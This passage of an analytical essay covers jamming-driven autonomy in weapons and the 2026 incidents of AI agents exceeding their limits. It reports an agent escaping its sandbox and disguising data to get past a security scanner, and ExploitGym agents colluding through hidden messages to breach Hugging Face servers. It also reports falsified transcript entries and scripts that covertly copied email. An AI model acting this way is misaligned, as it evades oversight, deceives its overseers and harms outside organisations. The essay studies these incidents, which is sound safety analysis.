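The war in Ukraine shows why jamming pushes armies toward autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones, and some drones now carry software that keeps following the target the pilot picked if the link fails during the last part of the flight. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60% of flights. A drone that needs its pilot to the end and hits 80% of the time with a working link would hit on 32% of flights overall. A drone that hits 60% of the time with or without the link would hit almost twice as often, even though it is less accurate than a piloted drone with a working link.

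A person still chose the target, so this isn't an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition. The drone is goal-directed for perhaps half a minute, and its goal ends on impact. It doesn't resist correction, but the pilot can no longer call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, because the order can't reach the drone.

Limits set in advance can partly replace the missing order. A drone might carry only enough battery for twenty minutes and be programmed not to attack outside a marked area. Designers also have to decide what it should do when it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, the commander can't call it off even if the situation has changed. An army under heavy jamming will be tempted to let more and more of its weapons continue without contact.

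### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over limits on autonomy. Anthropic provides AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to Bloomberg, the company insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force.

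The Pentagon says it already keeps people in charge of such decisions. So the two sides' public positions on human control are closer than the dispute suggests, and they disagree largely about who sets and enforces the limit. Trump's memo sets out the government's position. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memo is somewhat narrower, since it covers only companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

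The government's military concern is reasonable, because a supplier that can switch off a model in peacetime can also switch it off during a battle, as can anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems. But removing that ability also removes a second off switch, which could be useful if the developer found a fault that the military had missed.

### What armies select for

Neither side in this dispute wants a machine with its own aims. Trump's memo defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor it and take corrective action. Armies ask much the same of their officers. A commander sets the aim and lets subordinates choose the method, but they may not change the aim.

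Armies also have selfish reasons to want control. Their own troops are often near their weapons, so much of the harm from mistakes falls on their own side. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter to Hegseth in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that rushed changes to the directive could lead to friendly fire, and that the United States could lose its bases in an allied country after an accident there. An enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. These incentives are much weaker when the victims are civilians on the other side.

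Armies can still select systems that differ from the ones they want. The officials preparing the new command wrote in October that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is close to the selection process that Hendrycks describes, and the outcome depends on what the judges measure. Suppose one drone hits 60% of its targets and obeys 99% of recall orders, while another hits 65% and obeys 90%. If the exercise counts only hits, the second drone wins. In a campaign with 500 recall orders, it would fail to obey about 50, compared with about five for the first drone.

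What the Pentagon measures gives some reason to worry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten positions. These findings are a warning sign, but the survey was too small to describe the whole department, and some projects were at an early stage.

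Unlike most civilian customers, a military also needs weapons that resist being stopped by anyone except its own commanders, because the enemy will try to stop them. A drone submarine on a month-long silent patrol has to preserve itself, hide and distrust unexpected signals. Militaries therefore pay for behavior that the old rebuttals predicted a maximizer would develop without being asked.

This doesn't require the submarine to have lasting goals. Its designers can have it obey any order that carries the right secret code and ignore the rest, so it never has to judge whether an order serves the mission. They can also set a date for it to come home. The danger is greater if developers train the submarine through long simulated patrols and reward it only for completing the mission. If nearly every interruption in the simulations comes from the enemy, the submarine may learn to treat any interruption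 as an attack, including a genuine recall. Developers could reduce this risk by including many genuine recalls and rewarding the submarine for obeying them.

So for most weapons, military competition seems to favor fast, bounded agents over systems with goals of their own. Longer missions without contact weaken that conclusion, because the weapon has to do more of its own planning and nobody can correct it.

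### Systems that plan the campaign

Planning and command-support systems differ from weapons in ways that matter more for the old rebuttals. In June the Pentagon announced a system to give commanders faster access to better information. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called it an "interoperable network of AI agents" and said that human judgment would stay at the center of every targeting decision. A system like this is closer to a tool than a Harpy is, because it informs people who then act.

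A drone needs to know little beyond its target and route, but a campaign planner needs a model of the whole war, including its own side's computers, communications and chain of command. The planner's work can also last for months. Carlsmith calls these conditions agentic planning and strategic awareness. If such a system had learned to pursue good campaign results, it would benefit from more data, more computing power and fewer delays for human approval. It could honestly recommend all three, much as Armstrong's tool recommends becoming an agent, and the commander might well agree.

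A person can also remain in the loop while contributing very little. If ten officers each work a twelve-hour shift checking proposed targets, they have 7,200 minutes a day in total. They can spend 72 minutes on each target if the system proposes 100, but only about seven if it proposes 1,000. A person still approves every strike, but in seven minutes an officer can probably check little more than whether the file looks complete. Some targeting experts hope more AI will help, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. That would make the seven minutes more useful, provided the checking system doesn't make the same mistakes as the system that proposes the targets.

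Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons, or to autonomous cyber capabilities. Senior officials normally have to approve a new drone that chooses its own targets twice. A system that proposes a thousand targets a day for people to approve can fall outside that review, although it may have far more influence over who gets attacked.

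## Incidents with long-running agents and the pauses that followed

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gone well beyond their instructions during training or testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work as a result. These cases are evidence about whether training on long tasks leads agents to pursue goals nobody gave them. They also show what companies do when caution slows them down relative to rivals.

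### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When it ran into the limits of its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, it often kept looking for a way around them, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's public instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so to get past the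 scanner.

Both actions served the assigned task. In the GitHub case, the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. An agent with a secret aim would be unlikely to announce that it was evading a scanner. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs got longer. Training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer, so forgetting probably caused some of the trouble, and customers will pay to have that defect fixed.

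OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It published this account on July 20. On the same day, its investigators connected its agents to a much larger incident, which happened during tests that its monitoring didn't cover.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. From July 11 to 13, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their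 own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

Most of these agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work" (quoted in CyberScoop). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

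Until then, Platformer and others had believed that the agents wanted the answer key, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up their message board. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. But OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier, and nothing they did at Hugging Face could have raised their scores.

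The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Most of the 100 gave several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
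| Helping other agents | 21 |

They didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but other parts of the record support the last row. Some agents volunteered for experiments that ruined their own runs and could only help the others. An agent concerned only with its own score wouldn't do that, although several of the volunteers thought their scores were already lost. Another agent canceled a similar experiment because it risked failing its own task.

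The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others, so limiting each agent's budget didn't limit the project. This is a problem for the idea of bounded agents, which depends on the work stopping when the budget runs out.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns very rarely limited what the agents did, and that none of them tried to alert a person. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

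### Goals, habits or a bad test

The breach looks in many ways like the behavior Soares predicted, with agents treating each barrier as an obstacle on the way to a result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. These are classic instrumental goals. The agents also had much of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, since they knew they were in a test, how much budget they had left and which records a scorer might read. They weren't especially coherent as a group, since they got in each other's way and at least one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

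But the agents were mainly trying to pass a test, and the published accounts don't show any agent pursuing something after its test had stopped mattering. OpenAI could investigate this by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the environment and truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that only wanted to pass would submit its flag and stop. If an agent still tried to break into other systems, it would have some other reason for wanting access.

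OpenAI's search through its training records supports the explanation that the agents acted out of habit. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, one agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI thinks the secret messages developed from training in which it let agents work together.

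This fits Turner's account of reward but doesn't prove the cause, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards. The distinction between habit and goal is also less useful here, because an agent that spends days getting around barriers to reach one result, even out of habit, already wants that result in Soares's sense.

A later case fits the habit explanation better. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI said it suspected but was not sure that this came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Nobody has suggested a goal that the scripts would have served.

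The test was also faulty. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. When it later tested models with the instructions and surrounding software from those products, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. OpenAI calls the breach "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario".

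The faulty tasks explain when agents started looking for ways around barriers, but not why they didn't give up, as earlier models usually did. Ordinary work also includes many tasks that are impossible as given, because a file is missing or a password has expired. The 100-fold drop is better evidence for the skeptics, since an agent with a firm goal of its own shouldn't behave so differently when its operator changes the prompt and the software around it. But if 2% of sessions with an impossible task had ended in a break-in, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 200 break-ins per million such sessions.

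An experiment in October suggests the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. A research company, Trajectory Labs, told agents to obtain the official answers to math problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organization behind the benchmark, for confidential data. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand account, Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The agents' persistence came at least partly from the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about goals that models acquire in training.

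The three explanations are compatible, and all of them are probably needed to explain the July breach. Training had rewarded agents for getting around barriers, the test gave them barriers with no legitimate way through, and they went far beyond the limits of the assignment to try to pass. OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence because it is valuable for complex work, and its competitors have the same reason to do so. This supports the defenders' claim that commercial pressure produces agents that pursue a result persistently, but it doesn't show that such agents have lasting goals.

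### Companies that stopped

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also moved staff to safety work, as the journalist Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from August, says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

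On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an appeal titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

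OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

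The shelved release is probably the best evidence that competition doesn't always override restraint, because OpenAI delayed income from a finished model that wasn't bounded enough. The training pauses are weaker evidence because agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and the company had its own interest in repairing it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies will pay for control, but doesn't show that they would accept a large loss for public safety.

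The pauses were also short. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a rival that keeps training through an 11-day pause gains only about 7% in task length. Its task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 during a six-month pause, so a company willing to pause for 11 days might well refuse to pause for six months.

### What didn't stop

In February, before any of these pauses, Anthropic changed its policy of pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's own rules now reflect the argument from competition. The company still stopped some training six months later, when it had a specific problem to fix. Companies may find it much easier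 to stop for a known fault than to promise in advance to stop for a general risk.

OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Training resumed again on October 1. OpenAI said it had first barred internet access and used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

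The US government didn't ask for a slowdown. On September 29, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, though the same day he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026).

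California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had kept testing advanced models despite knowing its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the suit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. If the state wins, OpenAI and its rivals may have to bear more of the cost of such failures.

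Competition may do more harm through missed warnings than through open decisions to take a risk. An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Nobody has shown that these people were worried about rivals. OpenAI says those leading the response to a later outage didn't know about the message board, which could happen in any large organization. But a less hurried company might have investigated sooner.

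### Counting the incidents

The breach shows that agents trained for persistence can do this, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because even within this incident the rate depends on which agents we count.

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents in the tests, if OpenAI started 20,000 | 3.5% |
| About 1,200 that used the message board | 58% |
| 533 active on the board as the attack spread | Over 90% |

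The first row is a guess based on the low end of "tens of thousands", and the true share could be much lower. The last row matters more to a company whose agents can read each other's messages, because nearly every agent on the board at the time joined in.

Counts from the wider industry are even harder to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California's lawsuit says OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. These figures count different things, and none includes the number of sessions without incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. But that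 rate covers difficult test tasks and leaves out failed runs, so it can't be applied to ordinary work.

Companies also find more incidents when they look harder, so comparing published totals could make the most careful company look the worst. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs after July, while a company that does no monitoring will have no incidents to disclose.

Outside checks help, but the one in August was narrow. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the records and could remove non-public information. The investigators took no payment, though, and said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the removals they noted. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The agreed scope left out whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something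 worse, and how training had produced it. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover such questions and expects those investigations to take weeks or months.

In this limited check, Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, a problem that OpenAI's own report plays down. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two statements may refer to different records. All the false entries found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot, so the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed some.
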